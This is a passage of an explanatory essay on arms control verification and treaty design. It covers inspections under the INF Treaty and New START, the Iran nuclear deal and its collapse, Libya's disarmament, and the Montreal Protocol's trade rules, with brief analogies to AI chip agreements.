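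Inspectors also see things they did not come to check. A visit to a missile base may reveal how to attack it, and a visit to a factory the design of weapons that the treaty allows. A deal with inspectors must therefore also be worth more to the monitor than a conflict in which it uses what the inspectors have learned, and worth more to the arming state than expelling them and arming openly. In the example, expelling them is worth 3.32 to the arming state. A deal can survive only if inspections raise the monitor's payoff from conflict from 6 to no more than about 6.3. If inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would raise it to 6.5, the two states can't make a deal, although both would gain from restraint.

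Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The burden of exposure might keep a party from joining, as the first section explained. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure also gives the inspecting side a new reason to break the agreement.

### Palaces, battleships and missile silos

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons by 2003, though it planned to revive the programmes once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that most of the obstruction happened at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the security office that hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would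 endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. They had reason to, because Iraq had concealed much of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. After that, a lack of evidence reassured nobody. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for their explanation of Iraq's obstruction, since the American government was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have stopped once he proved that he had disarmed.

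In principle, a third party could remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for an international body, and the United States reportedly still used it for spying. The inspected state therefore has to trust that the third party is impartial and can keep the other side's agents out.

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one in time. The powers reached no such agreement on armies and air forces. Trained conscripts could quickly become soldiers, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

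Inspections could have dealt with this problem, as Allied supervision of defeated Germany had shown. But Britain's military stocks were so low that inspectors would have exposed its weakness. France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would have learned how little the guarantee was worth. A state can therefore refuse inspections because it has too few weapons, and its rivals may wrongly conclude that it has too many.

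In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman compare two American and Soviet attempts to cap long-range nuclear forces. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze with extensive inspections. Moscow rejected the proposal, and American officials privately did not want inspections on their own soil either. By the SALT I agreements of 1972, satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines. The negotiators dropped inspections and limited launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could see the launchers.

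The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows how important their cases were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Two treaties that admitted inspectors

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. In talks on these weapons in the early 1980s, the United States demanded the right to inspect any place at any time. Some officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. They nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops", because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA advised doing without inspections altogether.

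One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. The two sides settled on an X-ray scanner at the factory gate, designed by American engineers, that measured the second stage through the closed canister so inspectors could tell which missile was inside. The Soviets watched closely what the scanner revealed, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

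The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of weapons. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, capped their long-range nuclear forces. Their main terms were:

| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each side | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
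| Short-notice inspections a year | 20 for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | 18 |
| Minimum notice before inspectors reached the country | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Data exchange | Numbers and locations of missiles and launchers, updated every six months | Numbers, types and locations, updated every six months, plus notices of changes in between |
| Notice required to withdraw | Six months | Three months |

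Under the INF Treaty, inspectors first checked the declared stocks, then watched the missiles being destroyed, and later returned at short notice to confirm that the sites were still empty. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one factory. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and that the leaders of the American and Soviet teams signed the inspection report together.

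Destroying the missiles in stages over three years also limited what either side could lose by going first. If one side had stopped, the other could have stopped too. Both sides kept long-range missiles that the treaty did not cover.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After five years of diplomacy failed to resolve the dispute, the United States turned to the only remedy it had left. It withdrew from the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build the same kind of weapon.

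Warheads were harder to count under New START because a missile can carry several. Inspectors named the missile base they would visit only after arriving in the country, so the host had little time to rearrange anything. At the base they chose one missile, and the host covered its warheads before opening the nose section, so the inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing their design. Bombers were simpler because the treaty counted each one as a single warhead, however many it could carry.

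### New START after the inspectors left

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in America on equal terms. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then stopped supplying most of its data and notifications but said that it, too, would respect the limits.

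Each side thus retaliated for the loss of information by withholding its own, without adding weapons. American officials could no longer certify that Russia was complying, and thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. Both sides could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

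Each side could tolerate this uncertainty because a modest violation would not have disarmed it. Both had submarines at sea that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Both also had spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for them, so either could have answered the other's build-up with its own. Loading the warheads would have taken time, but the submarines could still have retaliated in the meantime. Either side could also withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice.

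In the terms of the first section, S was close to P, the payoff to each side if both raced. A state that kept to 1,550 warheads while its rival secretly deployed 1,700 would have lost little and could soon have caught up. Inspections mattered less for survival than for limiting suspicion, which is why some restraint outlasted them. That restraint might not have lasted under an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, where a few hidden warheads could have been decisive. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that, for new nuclear powers, a ban needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred weapons, because cheating on the ban makes a bigger difference.

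### The explanation from domestic politics

Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control, and the events of 1963 support this view well. Khrushchev told visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by offering three inspections. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and powerful members of Congress. On this view, each leader had to bargain over the number of inspections at home before bargaining over it with the other.

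Coe and Vaynman reply that the domestic quarrels arose from the trade-off. Hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections had carried no security risk, leaders could have adopted whatever level satisfied the most suspicious faction. Moscow accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they threatened no Soviet military secrets, so it did not refuse them on principle.

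More inspections in the Soviet Union could have reassured opponents of a test ban who feared cheating, but they would not have changed the minds of those who wanted to keep testing. American officials had resisted a ban in the 1950s because they considered new weapons urgent, and Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support in 1963 partly by promising vigorous underground testing.

The trade-off and domestic politics both help explain the Soviet change of course before the INF Treaty. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians concluded that inspections would embarrass the military more than they would endanger the country, and overruled him. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new judgement that the trade-off was mild. The decision was also a victory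 for one faction over another in a dispute partly about that trade-off, and a different leader might have sided with the generals.

### Technology that is hard to inspect

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. If an observer can't easily tell military from civilian use (low distinguishability), a monitor needs more access to be sure that nobody is cheating. If the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy (high integration), each visit is likely to expose more unrelated secrets.

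| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Warships and combat aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear fuel | Spacecraft since the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons |

Agreements are easiest in the top left and hardest in the bottom right. For warships and aircraft, states have relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. Nuclear fuel production needs intrusive inspection, but the plants contain few other military secrets.

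A technology can move between these categories. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its long-range missiles, which was another obstacle to the 1964 freeze. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the largest space rockets flew from well-known sites. American analysts could therefore tell them apart, which would have made SALT I easier to monitor even without better satellites.

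Spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons over time. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites, because American officials thought they could identify such weapons without them. A decade later, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. By then, a craft that could dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans had no acceptable way to prove it was harmless.

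In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify and that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much about other American systems. Talks on a ban failed repeatedly, even while the United States and the Soviet Union were agreeing to inspect each other's missile bases. Computer chips for AI pose a similar difficulty because, like spacecraft, they have many civilian and military uses.

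## The Iran nuclear deal and the limits of one-sided verification

American and Soviet inspectors worked for the two governments whose security was at stake. Most countries with nuclear plants instead admit inspectors from a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has a board of 35 governments. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire any, and they let the agency check through inspections and other measures called safeguards. In 2016 the agency also began checking extra limits that Iran had accepted in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. It found that Iran was complying, but the United States still reimposed its sanctions in 2018.

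### What the agency can and cannot conclude

A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors then check the declaration. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors measure only 517 kg, someone may have stolen the other 3 kg, it may be stuck in pipes and filters, or the measurements may be slightly off. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to defeat these checks, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there.

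The agency plans its inspections around two estimates. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses, and is set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had prepared everything else. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxide, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

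Inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, although the IAEA may accept longer delays in states where it has found no sign of undeclared work. This standard is weaker than the first section's definition of timely detection, because inspectors could meet it by discovering a diversion just as the bomb parts are finished, when other governments have no time left to respond.

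Checking declared plants does not reveal secret ones, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme showed in 1991. The agency therefore drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Where a state has one in force, the agency may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The agency draws this conclusion when it has searched widely and found no sign of any other use, which is not proof that there is none.

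The agency's analysis of how a state could obtain material for a bomb does not cover whether the state intends to. The agency also cannot punish anyone. Its board votes on whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the UN Security Council, whose members decide on any penalty. The inspectors may be impartial, but the board and the Council are both made up of governments with their own interests.

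### Limits first, relief second

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) was an agreement between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran's main commitments were:

- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of its oldest type, for 10 years
- no enrichment above 3.67 percent uranium-235 for 15 years
- a stockpile of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level for 15 years
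- no enrichment for 15 years at Fordow, a plant built into a mountain
- a redesigned reactor at Arak that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium

The agency could also monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25.

American officials judged these limits by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the deal lengthened it from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade. The permitted stockpile contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Breakout time leaves out the work of building the bomb itself, but lengthening it gave governments time to respond, which the agency's detection goals do not provide.

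If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve the dispute. Critics feared this was long enough to remove the evidence. It is probably long enough to hide documents or small equipment, but uranium leaves traces. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse that Iran had emptied the year before.

*Annex V* of the deal sets out the stages in which the parties exchanged commitments. The first two dates in this table come from Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

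| Stage | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Starts cutting back its programme | Prepare legal acts that will take effect later |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Has completed the first cuts, as the agency confirms | The EU ends its main economic sanctions; the United States waives its own; the Security Council ends its earlier resolutions |
| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Asks its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol | The American administration asks Congress to end the waived sanctions; the EU lifts most of the rest |
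| Termination Day, October 2025 | Keeps the limits that last longer than ten years | The Security Council closes the case |

Iran had to act first. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and had the core of the Arak reactor filled with concrete. Sanctions relief followed on the day the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed the work. But the American relief came through waivers, which a president could let lapse, and the administration did not have to ask Congress to lift sanctions permanently until the eighth year.

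### How snapback worked

Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran had cheated, so the negotiators reversed the question put to a vote. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution, and the other members could not override the veto.

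A complaint first had to go through a joint commission of the parties, then foreign ministers or an advisory panel, and then the commission again. This took 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. Sanctions could therefore return about 65 days after a complaint, well within the one-year breakout time. The resolution protected contracts that foreign companies had already signed, as long as the work was consistent with the deal and the UN resolutions. This made it less risky for them to do business with Iran early.

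Snapback was a strong but blunt penalty because it restored all the UN sanctions at once. Iran had said in advance that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping the deal, so using the penalty also put the inspections at risk.

### From compliance to war

Until May 2018 the agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within its limits, with small exceptions. Iran's stock of heavy water, which reactors like the one at Arak use, twice exceeded 130 tonnes, Iran's estimated need under the deal. The larger excess was 0.9 tonnes, and Iran shipped heavy water abroad to correct it. The agency had not yet reached the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities.

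President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He cited Israeli intelligence about Iran's past weapons work, but he cited no breach of the enrichment limits and did not use the dispute procedure. The restored American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but they could not make their companies risk losing the American market. By most estimates, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million.

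Iran kept to the limits for another year. From mid-2019 it exceeded them step by step, first the limit on its stockpile and then the limit on enrichment, arguing that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April, after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent. Most of the effort in enrichment comes early, when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 60 percent has fewer than one. In early 2023 an American official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

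The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. By then Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to an agency estimate in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That is about ten significant quantities.

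Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, seven weeks before it was due to expire. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had given up this right when it left the deal. Iran, Russia and China similarly argued that the European notification was invalid because the Europeans had not kept their own commitments under the deal.

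A second war began on 28 February 2026. After an April ceasefire, Iran and the United States negotiated a memorandum in June. Under its terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, as American officials explained in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal soon broke down over a dispute about the Strait of Hormuz, and talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

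In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can block any new penalty. Iran replied that the American and Israeli attacks caused the loss of access (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survives at one site, but it has been unable to check.

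### Who secured Iran's side of the bargain

The deal protected the two sides very differently.

| | Iran's nuclear limits | Sanctions relief |
|---|---|---|
| What could others observe? | Declared plants in detail, other sites after some delay | The law at once, its effect on trade only roughly |
| Who checked? | The IAEA | No independent body |
| How soon would a breach show? | Within days or weeks at declared plants | The same day if a government reimposed sanctions |
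| Who could respond? | Any other state in the deal, through snapback | Iran, by exceeding its own limits |
| What would the honest party lose? | Part of a year's warning | Trade, investment and years of nuclear work |

When the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran lacked a remedy. The deal committed the American administration not to reimpose the sanctions, but if it broke that promise, Iran's only recourse was to stop keeping its own promises. Iran could have complained to the Security Council, but the only penalty a complaint could trigger was the return of sanctions on Iran. More monitoring of the United States would not have helped Iran much, because Trump announced the withdrawal on television. An independent auditor might have been useful earlier, when many banks refused Iranian business despite the sanctions waivers and the parties disagreed about whether Washington was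 doing enough to reassure them.

The deal raised S, the first section's symbol for the payoff to a party whose partner cheats, much more for Western governments than for Iran. Iran's S was still above zero. The US Treasury estimated that Iran would gain access to about $50 billion in reserves frozen abroad, and no later president could take back money that Iran had already spent. Iran had also kept its engineers and thousands of centrifuges, so it could rebuild. But rebuilding protected Iran by shortening the warning time that the other governments had bargained for, and when Iran did rebuild, the United States and Israel, which had never been a party to the deal, eventually bombed the plants.

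Britain, France and Germany tried to act as a guarantor. In 2019 they set up a company called INSTEX to help European firms trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before closing in 2023. The three governments wanted to help, but their companies depended on a financial system that Washington controlled.

During the 2021 and 2022 talks on reviving the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American negotiators said they couldn't legally give one. Even a ratified treaty would have offered limited protection, since presidents can withdraw from treaties too. A deposit held by a third party, payable to Iran if sanctions returned without a finding of violation, would have come closer to a guarantee. But it would have been very hard to get through Congress, and a fund large enough to replace lost oil sales would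 have needed tens of billions of dollars a year. The June 2026 memorandum had the same weakness as the original deal, because Iran would have diluted its uranium in return for another waiver.

### The case for withdrawing

Supporters of the withdrawal argue that the deal was bad regardless of what the inspectors reported. Its most important limits would have expired, while Iran kept its expertise and gained money to expand. President Obama himself said in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the deal. The deal also set no limits on missiles. Resolution 2231 required states to comply with several other restrictions, but it merely "called upon" Iran to refrain from work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and only for eight years.

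Iran's record of concealment also supports this view. Outsiders exposed its secret plants at Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009, and the agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces suggests that its declarations were still incomplete while the deal was in force. A finding that Iran kept the agreed limits therefore did not show that it had disclosed everything.

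These objections show why a government might have refused to sign in 2015 or sought a stricter successor agreement. They are weaker reasons for leaving in 2018, when the centrifuge limits had more than seven years left and the stockpile limits more than twelve. The critics expected Iran to be close to a bomb after 2030, but it reached that point in the early 2020s, with fewer inspectors watching. Defenders of the withdrawal reply that the largest increases in enrichment came after Trump left office in January 2021, when buyers of Iranian oil had less to fear from American enforcement. The timing is right, but Iran had already broken the main limits and begun enriching to 20 percent before he left.

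Iran was also warned that the deal might not last, when 47 Republican senators told its leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen. Iran signed anyway, presumably because a few years of sanctions relief looked better than none. Its experience makes other states less willing to take a similar risk. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's argument about credible assurances implies that it also makes future threats of sanctions less effective.

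### Libya, 2003 and 2011

In December 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi announced he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment within weeks, and international inspectors verified the disarmament. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces were crushing an uprising, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him that October.

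North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first strikes that the bargain with Libya had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its programme. On this reading, disarmament is permanent, while the other side's goodwill lasts only as long as its current leaders and policies.

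Others dispute that lesson. Libya received the sanctions relief it had been promised, and the intervention was a response to the uprising rather than a later step in an existing plan. Much of Libya's centrifuge equipment was still in crates in 2003, so Gaddafi might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had kept trying. The chemical shells he had secretly kept did not deter anyone. North Korea had already tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the events of 2011 did not persuade it to build one.

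These objections weaken the claim that disarmament caused Gaddafi's fall, but a government deciding whether to disarm still faces a problem. It cares about its survival, which the bargain with Libya did not guarantee, and it cannot be sure what its partners will do in a crisis eight years later. Iran's leaders had watched Libya and still accepted limits in 2015, so the example did not rule out a deal, but they insisted on keeping centrifuges in the country.

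## The Montreal Protocol and the rewards of joining early

In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. CFCs destroy high-altitude ozone, which blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Every member of the United Nations later joined. The Iran deal gave Iran little protection if another party left, but the Montreal Protocol made it much safer to join early, partly because countries that stayed outside stood to lose trade with the members.

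### Why cutting alone was risky

A country that gave up CFCs alone paid the full cost but shared the benefit with the whole world. It could also lose industry, because foreign factories could keep making CFCs and the products that needed them, and undercut the country's own firms. Emissions would then move abroad instead of falling, which economists call leakage.

In a simple example with ten identical countries, giving up CFCs costs a country 8 and brings each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 4. A country that acts alone ends up with 4 − 8 = −4, or 2 − 8 = −6 if half of its former emissions reappear abroad. If all ten act, each ends up with 40 − 8 = 32. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by at least 4 if it keeps using CFCs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

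### The terms of the treaty

The Protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated CFC consumption in 1986 had ratified it. It did so on 1 January 1989. Until then no government had to cut anything, so each could ratify early without the risk of being bound alone. The consumption requirement also prevented 11 small countries from bringing the treaty into force without the large users.

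The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required parties first to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level and then to cut it in stages to half that level. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It also limited production, but producers could exceed that limit by up to 15 percent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that limiting consumption as well as production reduced leakage while some countries were still outside the treaty. The parties later turned the cuts into a complete phase-out, which rich countries finished by the end of 1995 and the rest of the world was due to finish by 2010.

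The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from these countries a year after the treaty took effect, and later rules covered exports and products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid the import bans if the parties found that it was following the rules and had supplied its data. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts judged this impracticable, and the parties never adopted it.

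Developing countries that used little CFC per person could delay each cut by ten years. Many still had no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties therefore agreed in London to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the Fund had been agreed. By July 2007 the rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

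*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) argues that such payments do not solve the problem of enforcement, because someone still has to make the rich countries pay. Barrett thinks the payments also mattered because threatening a poor country with trade restrictions is easier to defend if the countries making the threat also cover that country's costs.

The parties did not settle in 1987 how to respond to violations, but worked out a procedure over the next five years. A government that expects to miss its target can raise its own case, as can another party or the treaty's secretariat. A committee of ten parties looks for a solution, and the full meeting of the parties then decides whether to offer help, issue a warning or suspend privileges under the treaty, including trade. Governments have less reason to hide their difficulties because they can get help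 if they report them.

The first serious test came in the mid-1990s, when Russia's government warned that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. According to Barrett, the other parties responded with a threat, "more implicit than explicit", to restrict Russia's trade, and the threat worked. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Foreign donors had helped pay to close the plants, so the threat was not the only reason.

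### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett's main claim is that the trade limits made joining the treaty a coordination problem, like the first section's assurance game but with many players, even though protecting the ozone layer remained a prisoner's dilemma.

Lecture slides on Barrett's later work, Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), set out a simple version of the model. A trade ban stops leakage, but it costs every country the gains from trade with each country on the other side of the divide. Suppose that in the ten-country example this loss is 2 for each lost trading partner. If z other countries have joined, the payoffs are

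joining: 4(z + 1) − 8 − 2(9 − z)

staying out: 4z − 2z.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 |
| 9 | 32 | 18 |

The tipping point lies between five and six members. A country that joins before that point loses more from broken trade than it gains, while one that stays out after it cuts itself off from most of the world. Universal membership and a treaty with no members are both stable, so the trade ban alone doesn't make it safe to go first, and the first country to join would get a payoff of −22.

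The entry threshold removes that danger. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when seven countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies before six others have loses nothing, because nobody has to cut production or stop trading yet. The seventh brings the treaty into force and gets 14, rather than the 0 it would get by refusing. The last three also do better inside than outside. Ratifying is therefore never worse than waiting, whatever a government expects the others to do. A threshold of three would have been a mistake, because the first three members would each have got −10 while they waited for others to follow.

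*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) interprets the Montreal Protocol's minimum participation rule in this way. It also reports a laboratory experiment in which players could make cooperation on trade depend on contributions to a shared good. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link the two issues for everybody. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Players tried the link less often under the second rule, but they coordinated more successfully when they did, and they earned more overall.

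The threat of a trade ban also has to be believable, and outsiders may doubt it because a ban hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett argues that leakage, which made it risky to act alone, also made the threat credible by giving a large group a reason to punish outsiders. In the example, with seven members and three outsiders, each member loses 6 in trade from the ban, while the members' cuts are worth 28 to each of them. If more than about 21 percent of those cuts would leak to the outsiders without a ban, the members are better off imposing it.

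Barrett adds that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter members from violating it. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, and smaller violations need only smaller punishments. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Under its penalty rule, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country's next limit required its consent, so it could demand a generous one or leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left in 2011.

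### Was it the trade rules?

Several countries acted before the treaty existed. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. A decade later, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the Protocol's limits would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits of more than a trillion dollars, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* makes the same point about influential states generally, and also credits the treaty's success to strong scientific agreement and the availability of reasonable substitutes.

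The companies that made CFCs had their own reasons to support the treaty, since they were also the best placed to develop replacements. Worldwide limits shifted demand from CFCs, where these companies competed with cheap imitators, to the replacements, where they had a head start. Barrett concedes all this and calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable".

These facts explain why the leaders were willing to act, but they explain less well why almost every other country followed. A country that made no CFCs, used few and expected little skin cancer had much less to gain from the treaty itself. But if it stayed out, it stood to lose supplies for its refrigerators and customers for its exports. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015), which found that early adoption by some countries led others to adopt because of the trade restriction. This finding fits a tipping point better than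 it fits a world in which each country simply weighed its own costs and benefits.

The evidence is still indirect. Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the trade ban, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary. The Fund and the ban were introduced within a few years of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects on developing countries. Most plausibly, rich countries joined out of self-interest, and the rest joined because of the payments and trade rules.

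That limits how far other treaties can copy the design. The trade penalty only had to outweigh a modest cost, because substitutes were cheap. Where restraint costs more, the penalty must be larger, and Barrett argues that larger penalties are usually less credible because they also do more harm to the countries that impose them. Trade penalties are also harder to apply to climate change, because producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases and customs officers can't work out how much was emitted in making each product. The approach suits narrower markets better. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, to the Protocol, has its own trade measure that takes effect only after enough countries have joined. Some proposals would similarly reserve AI chips for countries that join an AI agreement.

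### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Protocol had banned production worldwide from 2010. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk each year as the stock ran down.

Instead, emissions rose. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), a team led from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the team estimated that emissions had risen 25 percent, from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000.

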